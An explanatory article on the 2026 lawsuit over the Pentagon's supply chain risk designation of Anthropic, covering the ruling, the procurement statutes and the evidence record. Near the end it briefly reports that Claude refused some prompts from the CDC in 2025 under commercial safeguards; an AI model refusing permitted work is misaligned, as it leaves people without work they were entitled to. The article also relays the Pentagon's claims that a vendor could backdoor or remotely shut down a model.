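# The August 2026 ruling that the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was "illegal and baseless"

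## What led to the designation, and what did the court decide?

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* is a lawsuit over the US government's attempt to cut off Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) broke the law when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Under the statute used for the designation, this is the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary of the case, was still the only one in September 2026. The court papers call the department the Department of War, a name from a presidential order of September 2025.

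The lawsuit arose from a disagreement about whether the company that builds military AI or the department that uses it should set its limits. Lin did not take a side. In an earlier opinion from March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon may choose its own AI products and may stop using Claude. The case concerned what the government did beyond that. Her August ruling did not settle every claim about Anthropic's status, because on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different statute.

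### Claude in the military before the dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Lin dated the start to November of that year, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, but *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (Anthropic, 2026) gave June. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Claude Gov can, for instance, analyze documents marked Top Secret.

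Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the commercial product. By January 2026 the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and these two restrictions became the center of the dispute. They existed only as contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, as Lin found in the 27 August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

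For a long time the Pentagon did not object to the restrictions. While they were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support classified projects at the Top Secret level. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

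### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that no vendor should add its own limits to operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

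Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Michael and later in public. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that the law had not kept up with the technology. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, its objection was about reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and the Pentagon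 had not accepted an offer of joint research on the problem.

Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Michael told the court in a declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He took this as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations apart from the restrictions themselves, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one.

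Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on 12 February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject. News stories quoted Hegseth as rejecting AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described the meeting as tense. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and later gave the fullest account in sworn testimony, which the government did not dispute. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure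 or open to tampering. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. As an alternative, he raised using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

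Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the Pentagon may pick contractors who share its views. He also promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another provider.

### The three challenged actions

The government answered with three measures in five days, which Lin's order calls the challenged actions. They differ a great deal in reach.

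President Trump acted first, posting a Presidential Directive on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. It told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and declared that the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. The ban applied regardless of how sensitive an agency's work was. In March, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which the ban would have stopped from using Claude to design its website.

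A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive on X (the "Hegseth Directive"). It instructed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and separately declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this ban a secondary boycott because it worked through Anthropic's customers and partners. Taken literally, it meant that a defense contractor could not use a Claude-powered customer service chatbot. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and ended with "This decision is final."

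Neither man cited a statute. Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the contractor boycott. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over unrelated dealings with Anthropic. When asked why Hegseth had made the statement, the lawyer said he did not know. Yet the government would not consent to a court order blocking the boycott, and Hegseth had not withdrawn the post when Lin ruled in August.

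On 3 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination under Section 3252, a procurement statute for national security systems. Anthropic received the accompanying letter on 4 March. Hegseth found that the use of Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems presented a supply chain risk, that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The designation excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for those systems. It took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the Pentagon. The letter did not give the factual basis for the designation. Anthropic saw that only after it had sued, when the government produced a four-page risk analysis by Michael, dated 2 March.

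On paper, the designation was much narrower than the posts. The government's lawyer agreed in March that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system. Amodei (2026) likewise told customers on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's internal instructions were broader. The same day, its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days.

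A second letter, which also arrived on 4 March, made a similar designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security. That letter was not part of the case before Lin. The contract talks continued throughout. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The lawsuit

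Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and challenges under one of them, Section 4713, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reported that petition on the day of filing. Anthropic made its other claims in a complaint in San Francisco against the Pentagon, Hegseth and many other agencies and their heads. That case was assigned to Lin, whom President Biden appointed (Huamani, *Judge*, Associated Press, 2026).

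Anthropic asked for emergency relief. Lin moved slightly more slowly so that the government could respond and more evidence could be gathered, and she heard argument on 24 March. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyers told her that it designated the company because its attempt to limit military use of its models had made it untrustworthy, not because it had openly opposed the Pentagon's position. They added that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security.

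On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds things in place until a court reaches a final decision. To get one, a party must show that it will probably win and probably suffer harm that no later remedy can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from carrying out any of the three challenged actions. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means, and delayed the order by seven days to give the government time to appeal.

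The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, then put the appeal on hold until the Washington court had ruled in the parallel case. Both sides asked the San Francisco court for a final decision through summary judgment, Anthropic on 10 June and the government on 24 June.

Lin heard both motions on 30 July. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups filed in support of Anthropic, lists the hearing on its cover for 10:00 a.m. that day, and two reporters covered it that day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse gives the date as 27 July, which must be a mistake. Lin opened by saying that the record had in some ways "gotten worse for the government" since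 March, according to Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026).

In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that the Pentagon has to be able to rely on an AI vendor's candor. He said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a frontier AI model, and that every new version gives the vendor another chance to add an undisclosed restriction (Parloff, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that this opacity was common to all such companies, and that a real saboteur would have agreed to anything and then done the damage quietly.

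### How the judge had to decide

Both sides asked for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. A judge may grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law entitles one of them to win. A dispute is genuine only if a reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence, and the judge must read that evidence in the way most favorable to the side that stands to lose. Lin could therefore treat a point as settled where Anthropic offered sworn evidence and the government offered none in reply.

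Several of the claims rested on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which courts review federal agency actions. A court may set aside an action if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if it relies on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or contradicts the agency's own evidence. The standard is deferential, so a judge cannot overturn a decision just because they would have weighed the risks differently. The challenger carries the burden of persuasion.

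A court decides APA claims mainly on the administrative record, the documents that an agency certifies as the basis of its decision. It asks whether those documents permitted the agency to decide as it did. It considers outside material only in exceptional cases, for instance to explain unfamiliar technology or to show bad faith. Lin admitted some outside material on both grounds, including Michael's email of 4 March, but wrote that her APA conclusions did not depend on it. For the constitutional claims, she was allowed to consider evidence beyond the record and did so.

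### The ruling of 27 August

The ruling's best-known words appear on the second page, in the introduction. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but that "the evidence demonstrates that the broad measures imposed on Anthropic were illegal and baseless." Her opening paragraph shows that these measures were the designation, the order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the ban on business between defense contractors and the company. It is therefore accurate to say that she called the designation illegal and baseless, but she was also describing the other two measures.

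"Illegal" summarizes several separate holdings, not all of which apply to each of the three actions. "Baseless", which is not a term from the APA, summarizes Lin's view of the evidence. She had written a few lines earlier that the government had shown no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the challenged actions violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for protected speech. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process because the government gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand. Lin found several violations of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) as well: Hegseth had no authority for the contractor boycott, Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, the Pentagon skipped steps required by Section 3252 and its own regulations,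 and the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The Pentagon and eight other agencies also violated Section 558 of the APA when they stopped using Anthropic's products.

Lin ruled for the government on some points. She rejected the claim that the Presidential Directive exceeded the President's powers, because Anthropic had not met its burden on that theory. She also entered judgment for agencies that had taken no part in the measures. On the Section 558 claim, she entered judgment for five more agencies because she did not consider their actions final.

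## What legal authority did the Pentagon invoke?

The Pentagon used two procurement statutes against Anthropic. Each lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases to reduce a supply chain risk. Section 3252, the basis of the designation that Judge Lin struck down, protects only the military's national security systems. Any executive agency can use Section 4713, the basis of the parallel designation, which applies to almost any information technology and defines the risk more broadly.

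### The origins of Section 3252

Congress enacted the provision as Section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, part of a yearly series of laws that set military policy. The Senate committee behind it worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left military networks open to attack. In a 2010 report, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August ruling, the committee described a growing risk that suppliers would introduce "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects" into critical systems. A commentary on the legal affairs site Lawfare links the law to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks.

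The Pentagon at first understood the law in much the same way. Its 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Department of Defense's final purchasing rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), took effect on 30 October 2015. Congress added the provision to the US Code in 2018, and it has been section 3252 since 2022.

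### The definition of supply chain risk

The US Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines "supply chain risk" as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a covered system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on or impair the system.

Section 3252 requires the actor to be an adversary, but it does not define the word or require the adversary to be foreign, so the text does not plainly rule out an American company. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention spies and terrorists, which suggests a narrower meaning.

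The adversary must also sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The first two involve an intent to harm, so an honest programming error would not ordinarily count. "Otherwise subvert" is broader, and the government could try to fit many kinds of interference under it. But the verbs around it suggest covert or malicious acts, and Lin read the definition that way.

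The interference can come at any stage of a system's life, from design and manufacturing to operation and maintenance, and it must serve to spy on the system's operation or to deny, disrupt or degrade it. Maintenance is important for software because suppliers keep sending new versions after the sale. The Pentagon eventually centered its argument about Claude on the possibility of interference through these new versions.

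The definition requires the Pentagon to show only that an adversary "may" commit sabotage, not that a supplier already has. That wording helps the government because judges generally defer to the executive branch's predictions about national security. Lin and the government disagreed over whether a supplier's open refusal of certain contract terms could be evidence of such a risk.

### Which systems the law protects

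A covered system is a "national security system", a category that Congress defined in another statute. The DFARS's *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, lists what qualifies. The category includes information systems used for intelligence, national security cryptology or commanding military forces, and systems that are an integral part of a weapon. It also includes systems that a military or intelligence mission directly depends on and systems that hold classified information. An ordinary payroll or personnel system does not qualify just because the military needs it.

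The law also applies to components of covered systems. A "covered item of supply" is information technology that the Pentagon buys for inclusion in a covered system and whose corruption could put that system at risk. This includes software, so Claude could be such an item if a contractor built it into a classified intelligence system.

Most of a contractor's own tools fall outside the definition. Equipment a contractor uses counts only if the contract requires its use, or if the work requires it to a significant extent. Anything the contractor acquires incidentally does not count. This limit is consistent with the government's concession in March about contractors' use of Claude Code.

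### What an exclusion does

Section 3252 authorizes "covered procurement actions", which are decisions within particular purchases. The secretary of defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, may reject a bidder that fails a qualification standard meant to reduce supply chain risk, or one that scores too poorly when the Pentagon rates proposals on that risk. The word "designation" does not appear in the statute, although both sides and the judge used it.

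A secretary may also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or direct a contractor for a covered system to exclude a particular source. This power was especially relevant because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies.

A secretary can use these powers only in a purchase that already includes a requirement about supply chain risk. In practice this condition is easy to meet, because the DFARS requires officials to put a supply chain risk clause in every contract for a covered system, part of one, or technology that supports one.

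### The required steps

Before acting, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials or other relevant officials in the department;
2. find in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk;
3. find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
4. notify the congressional defense committees, and also the intelligence committees if the system belongs to an intelligence program.

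The notice to Congress must summarize the risk assessment and the reasons for the decision. It must also discuss which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would be inadequate. Lin regarded this requirement as a safeguard for the written finding on alternatives because it puts the secretary's analysis on record and before Congress.

The Pentagon's own regulations add checks. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer must jointly recommend the action, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. They must conclude that the risk to a covered system is "significant". The under secretary for acquisition must also agree to the final determination.

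These checks were in the statute until December 2024. Congress then replaced the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment with a simpler duty to consult, and dropped the requirement that the under secretary for acquisition agree, as the amendment notes in the US Code show. The Pentagon did not make the same change to its regulations. An agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them, so the older checks still applied to Anthropic, but only as regulations. Lin later found that the Pentagon had missed steps under both the statute and the regulations.

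### The power to withhold reasons

Section 3252 also allows a secretary to keep the basis for an exclusion secret after finding in writing that disclosure would pose a greater risk to national security than secrecy. The Pentagon then tells the affected parties only what they need to know for the exclusion to work. It must also alert other agencies that may face the same risk, and keep those notices confidential.

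Once a secretary has restricted disclosure, the statute bars review of actions "under such authority" in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contract awards, "or in any Federal court". The scope of this bar is unclear. Another Lawfare commentary argued that "such authority" may refer only to the power to withhold information, in which case a company could still challenge the exclusion itself.

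In Lin's court, the government cited the disclosure power to argue that it had given Anthropic all the process the Constitution required. Lin disagreed. The government had offered no evidence that sensitive information prevented it from giving notice, and it had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

### What Section 3252 does not authorize

Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies' purchases. The Pentagon can warn another agency about a supplier, but that agency needs its own legal authority to exclude that supplier. The statute therefore could not support President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology.

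Section 3252 also does not cover what military contractors do outside covered systems. A secretary may use it to direct a company that is building an intelligence system to leave Claude out of that system, but not to make the company stop using Claude in its human resources department. An analysis on the national security law site Just Security concluded that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his statutory authority. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute authorized the contractor boycott.

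### Ordinary suspension and debarment

The government has more general ways to stop doing business with a company. Debarment keeps a contractor from receiving federal contracts for a set period, typically because of misconduct such as fraud. Suspension does so temporarily, during an investigation or legal proceeding. Both have procedures for contesting the action.

Section 3252 does not include those procedures. Lin presumed this was because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors without due process rights. The written findings and the notice to Congress serve as safeguards instead. This makes sense for a front company run by foreign spies, which could use a warning to cover its tracks, but it is harder to justify for a domestic company with a large federal business. Lin held that such a company has a constitutional right to advance notice unless the government can show a real emergency,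 even if the secretary follows every step in the statute.

The government defended its use of Section 3252 by arguing that its normal procurement powers would not deal adequately with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Lin replied that the Michael memorandum, the risk analysis behind the designation, had not mentioned this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to address it. For example, contractors generally may not give a suspended or debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Anthropic also sells Claude commercially, so the rule might not fully address the government's concern.

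### Section 4713

Congress enacted Section 4713 in 2018 in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which is part of the *SECURE Technology Act*. The head of any executive agency, including the secretary of defense, may use it. The power was originally due to expire after five years, but the current text in the US Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, keeps it in force until 31 December 2033.

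Its definition of supply chain risk resembles the one in Section 3252 but is broader in almost every respect. The danger may come from "any person", not only an adversary. The harmful acts include extracting data, and the list ends with the general verb "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The statute protects "covered articles", which include cloud services, telecommunications equipment, and hardware or software with embedded information technology, so an agency's ordinary email system would qualify.

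Unlike Section 3252, Section 4713 gives the supplier a right to respond. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action against a significant risk. The agency must then notify the supplier and explain the basis for the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement interests permit. The supplier has 30 days to submit information and arguments.

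The agency head may decide only after considering any response. As under Section 3252, the decision must include written findings that the action is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It must also specify which purchase or class of purchases it covers. The agency then notifies Congress and must review the determination every year.

An agency head can act before hearing from the supplier if "an urgent national security interest" requires it. The agency may then delay its notices to the supplier and Congress, but only to the extent necessary to address that interest. As soon as practicable afterward, it must still notify the supplier, promptly consider any reply, and change its determination if appropriate.

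The Pentagon used this faster procedure against Anthropic. In its petition to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) quoted the notice of 4 March, in which the Pentagon said it had concluded that Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk in its covered procurements. The formal determination was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the court in a later brief that it did not receive it until 19 March. When the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on Anthropic's request for emergency relief in April, it called the case "novel and difficult". The open questions included what counts as a supply chain risk under Section 4713 and what kind of urgency justifies the shortened procedure.

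The 2018 act also created a legal process for banning a supplier across the government. The Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend that agencies exclude a supplier, which then has 30 days to object. The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence can each issue an exclusion order for their part of the government, and together their orders can cover the whole government. President Trump's directive did not cite this process.

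### Why one dispute became two cases

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over claims under Section 4713. A supplier must petition that court directly within 60 days of receiving notice. The judges may examine classified evidence that the supplier cannot see. They can overturn the agency's action if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the agency's authority, procedurally improper, or without substantial support in the record.

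Section 3252 has no comparable review procedure, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act and the Constitution. It challenged the two directives in the same lawsuit.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | Head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
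| What it protects | National security systems and their components | Information technology and telecommunications generally |
| Supplier's chance to respond | None in the statute | 30 days, which an agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier can sue | Ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |

Lin's ruling against one of the two designations left the other in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The statutes allow different results because one covers "any person" and the other only an adversary.

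### Earlier uses

It is hard to know how often the government had used either power before. Under Section 3252, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier while telling only the parties and agencies that need to know. Under Section 4713, an agency must keep its notice confidential until it has made its determination, and it reports such actions yearly to congressional committees. The lack of a well-known earlier case is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

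Anthropic is the first American company publicly known to have received the label, and Parloff called its Section 3252 designation "unprecedented". The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, called the law behind Section 4713 "rarely used". Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government typically reserves the designation for companies from countries it views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The confidentiality rules make that claim hard to check. Section 4713 expressly forbids action based solely on foreign ownership.

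## What evidence did the Pentagon put on record?

Section 3252 allowed the Pentagon to act on a prediction about sabotage, but officials still had to put their reasons in writing. The administrative record that the government certified for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has pages numbered past 1,500, but much of it consists of emails from the contract talks, Amodei's public writings, news stories, and messages in which other agencies told their staff to stop using Claude. The Pentagon's argument that Anthropic was a supply chain risk fills four pages, in a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with the company. In its August ruling, the court called the record "slim" and found that this memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

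### The documents

| Date | Document | Author | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2025 | Emails and draft contract terms | Amodei and Michael | Each side's position on the usage restrictions |
| January and February 2026 | An essay, a *New York Times* interview and news stories | Amodei and journalists | The public side of the dispute |
| 26 February | Preliminary due diligence report | An outside vendor | No evidence of the alleged risks, according to Lin |
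| 27 February | Two social media posts | Trump and Hegseth | The announcement of the result |
| 2 March | Michael memorandum | Michael | The risk analysis |
| 3 March | Joint recommendation | The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer | An endorsement of the designation |
| 3 March | Formal determination and letters to Congress | Hegseth | The findings that Section 3252 requires |
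| 5 March | Removal instructions | The chief information officer | Orders for carrying out the designation |
| 17 and 24 March | Two court declarations | Michael | Later explanations of the memorandum |

In their joint recommendation, the two officials added one reason, that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert its product because the company continuously updates it. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they had not explained why this made Anthropic riskier than any other company that regularly updates its software. The officials also wrote that the chief information officer had provided the risk analysis, but they attached Michael's.

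Hegseth told congressional committees in six identical letters that the determination was based "in part" on a risk analysis, along with input from senior officials, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. That wording suggests that he had other material. Lin found no analysis behind the designation except Michael's, so the Pentagon left any such material out of the record.

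The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued the removal instructions. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dated them 6 March, a day later than Lin did. Davies called Anthropic's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk", but she was telling commanders how to carry out a decision Hegseth had already made.

The Pentagon produced a similar set of papers in the Washington case. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the copy of Michael's memorandum in that set had no date. Lin dated the memorandum to 2 March, citing a list the government had filed with the record.

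### Michael's account of a rising risk

Michael wrote that "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into "an unacceptable national security threat". He described how this happened in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms of service that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. Anthropic asserted that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
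3. In the last weeks of the talks, Anthropic used them for its own public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. During active military operations, Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly permitted.

The four steps concerned what Anthropic might want to do, and none of them is a technical finding. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Michael made claims about what Anthropic would be able to do, covering backdoors, remote shutdown and altered models. He combined motive and ability when he wrote that a "hostile party" had the "motive, means, and opportunity" to introduce vulnerabilities into military systems.

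The account of motive became more important as the case went on. By the summer, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left its claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic as a supplier.

Michael was an unusual choice to write the analysis because he was a party to the dispute he was assessing. He was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei when he wrote that Anthropic was hostile. But he knew the talks firsthand, and he later told the court that his office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025.

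### The "operational veto"

Michael argued that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by putting restrictive terms into its contracts. Hegseth had already used the word "veto" at the 24 February meeting and in his post on X.

Neither side disputed the facts behind this claim. Anthropic's terms prohibited some uses that the law allowed, and the company refused to drop the last two restrictions. The Pentagon's objection was understandable, because an officer who wanted to use Claude for a lawful purpose that the terms prohibited would have had to break the contract, get Anthropic's consent or use another product.

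The restrictions did not give Anthropic a "veto" in the usual sense of a power to stop a particular decision. They ruled out two kinds of use in advance, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where they had obstructed an operation. In a 15 January email, he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

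Anthropic also pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had never said he intended to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic mass surveillance. That makes it harder to see the restrictions as an immediate danger to operations, though the Pentagon could still object in principle because it may want to keep those uses available. Michael described the contract terms as a "veto" but offered no separate evidence of one.

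### The "approval role"

Michael did not say in the memorandum when or how Anthropic had asked for an approval role. He explained this only in his declaration of 24 March, where he cited the 4 December meeting and the remark about calling Anthropic in real time for an exception.

This claim is the best supported of the four, because Michael gave sworn testimony about a specific conversation. It also raises a real problem, since a commander who needed an exception in the middle of an operation would have to rely on a company executive to decide over the phone whether the military could do something lawful.

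Lin instead described the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to make exceptions to its restrictions. Without exceptions, the two restrictions would have been absolute, and the military would have had less freedom.

Anthropic denied wanting an approval role. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, swore that the company had never sought "to dictate how the government conducts its missions". The company also proposed contract language disclaiming any such authority, which would have let the Pentagon settle the point in writing. Both accounts can be true, since a company can offer to consider exceptions without wanting to supervise operations.

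The meeting's date also fits poorly with Michael's account of a risk that kept rising. The meeting took place on 4 December, at the start of the negotiations recorded in the emails, and the Pentagon kept negotiating for three months before it called Anthropic a threat.

### The question about a military operation

Michael's last step, which the ruling calls the "Operation Incident", is potentially the most serious. If Anthropic objected to a use of Claude that its contract allowed, the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether it would stay within the limits of its own restrictions.

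The record contains very little about what happened. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had commented to a vendor that supplies the Pentagon with software for supporting operations. Lin could not tell from the record what the comment was about. The executive might have doubted that Claude could do the task, or thought the use immoral or illegal. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

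The government also did not dispute that Amodei cleared the matter up before the designation by telling the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. In his public statement of 26 February, he wrote more broadly that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The Pentagon did not have to believe him, but Michael left his assurance out of the account of rising risk and gave no reason for doubting it.

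Michael described a related concern to the press a few days after the designation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, described the moment when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access to it. That is a sensible worry for any buyer with one critical supplier, but it is about the supplier leaving, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

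### Anthropic's public statements

Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, citing public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. Anthropic did argue its case in public. Amodei's January essay alone takes up 88 pages of the record, and his *New York Times* interview another 49.

Whether these statements were hostile is a matter of judgment. The essay was about AI in general and called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The news stories of January and February cited "people familiar with the matter", so it is unclear who had talked to the reporters. On the Pentagon's side, Hegseth publicly criticized restricted AI models, and Michael commented on Anthropic to reporters. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to remarks by "senior administration officials".

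Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the private talks "remained cordial and amicable" through 27 February. Michael had written in the memorandum of Anthropic's "hostility in negotiations", but he did not contradict Heck in either of his declarations.

Lin inferred that Michael had found a supply chain risk "principally" because of Anthropic's behavior in the press. Michael put the contract terms and the approval role first, and a reader could give them as much weight as the publicity. Lin based her reading on the rest of the record. The restrictions had long been in force without causing alarm, and the Pentagon raised a designation only after the dispute had become public. She treated these facts as evidence of retaliation.

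### Two matters raised in the lawsuit

The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the version built for national security customers. Amodei mentioned the problem in an email to Michael during the contract talks and said it was "almost resolved".

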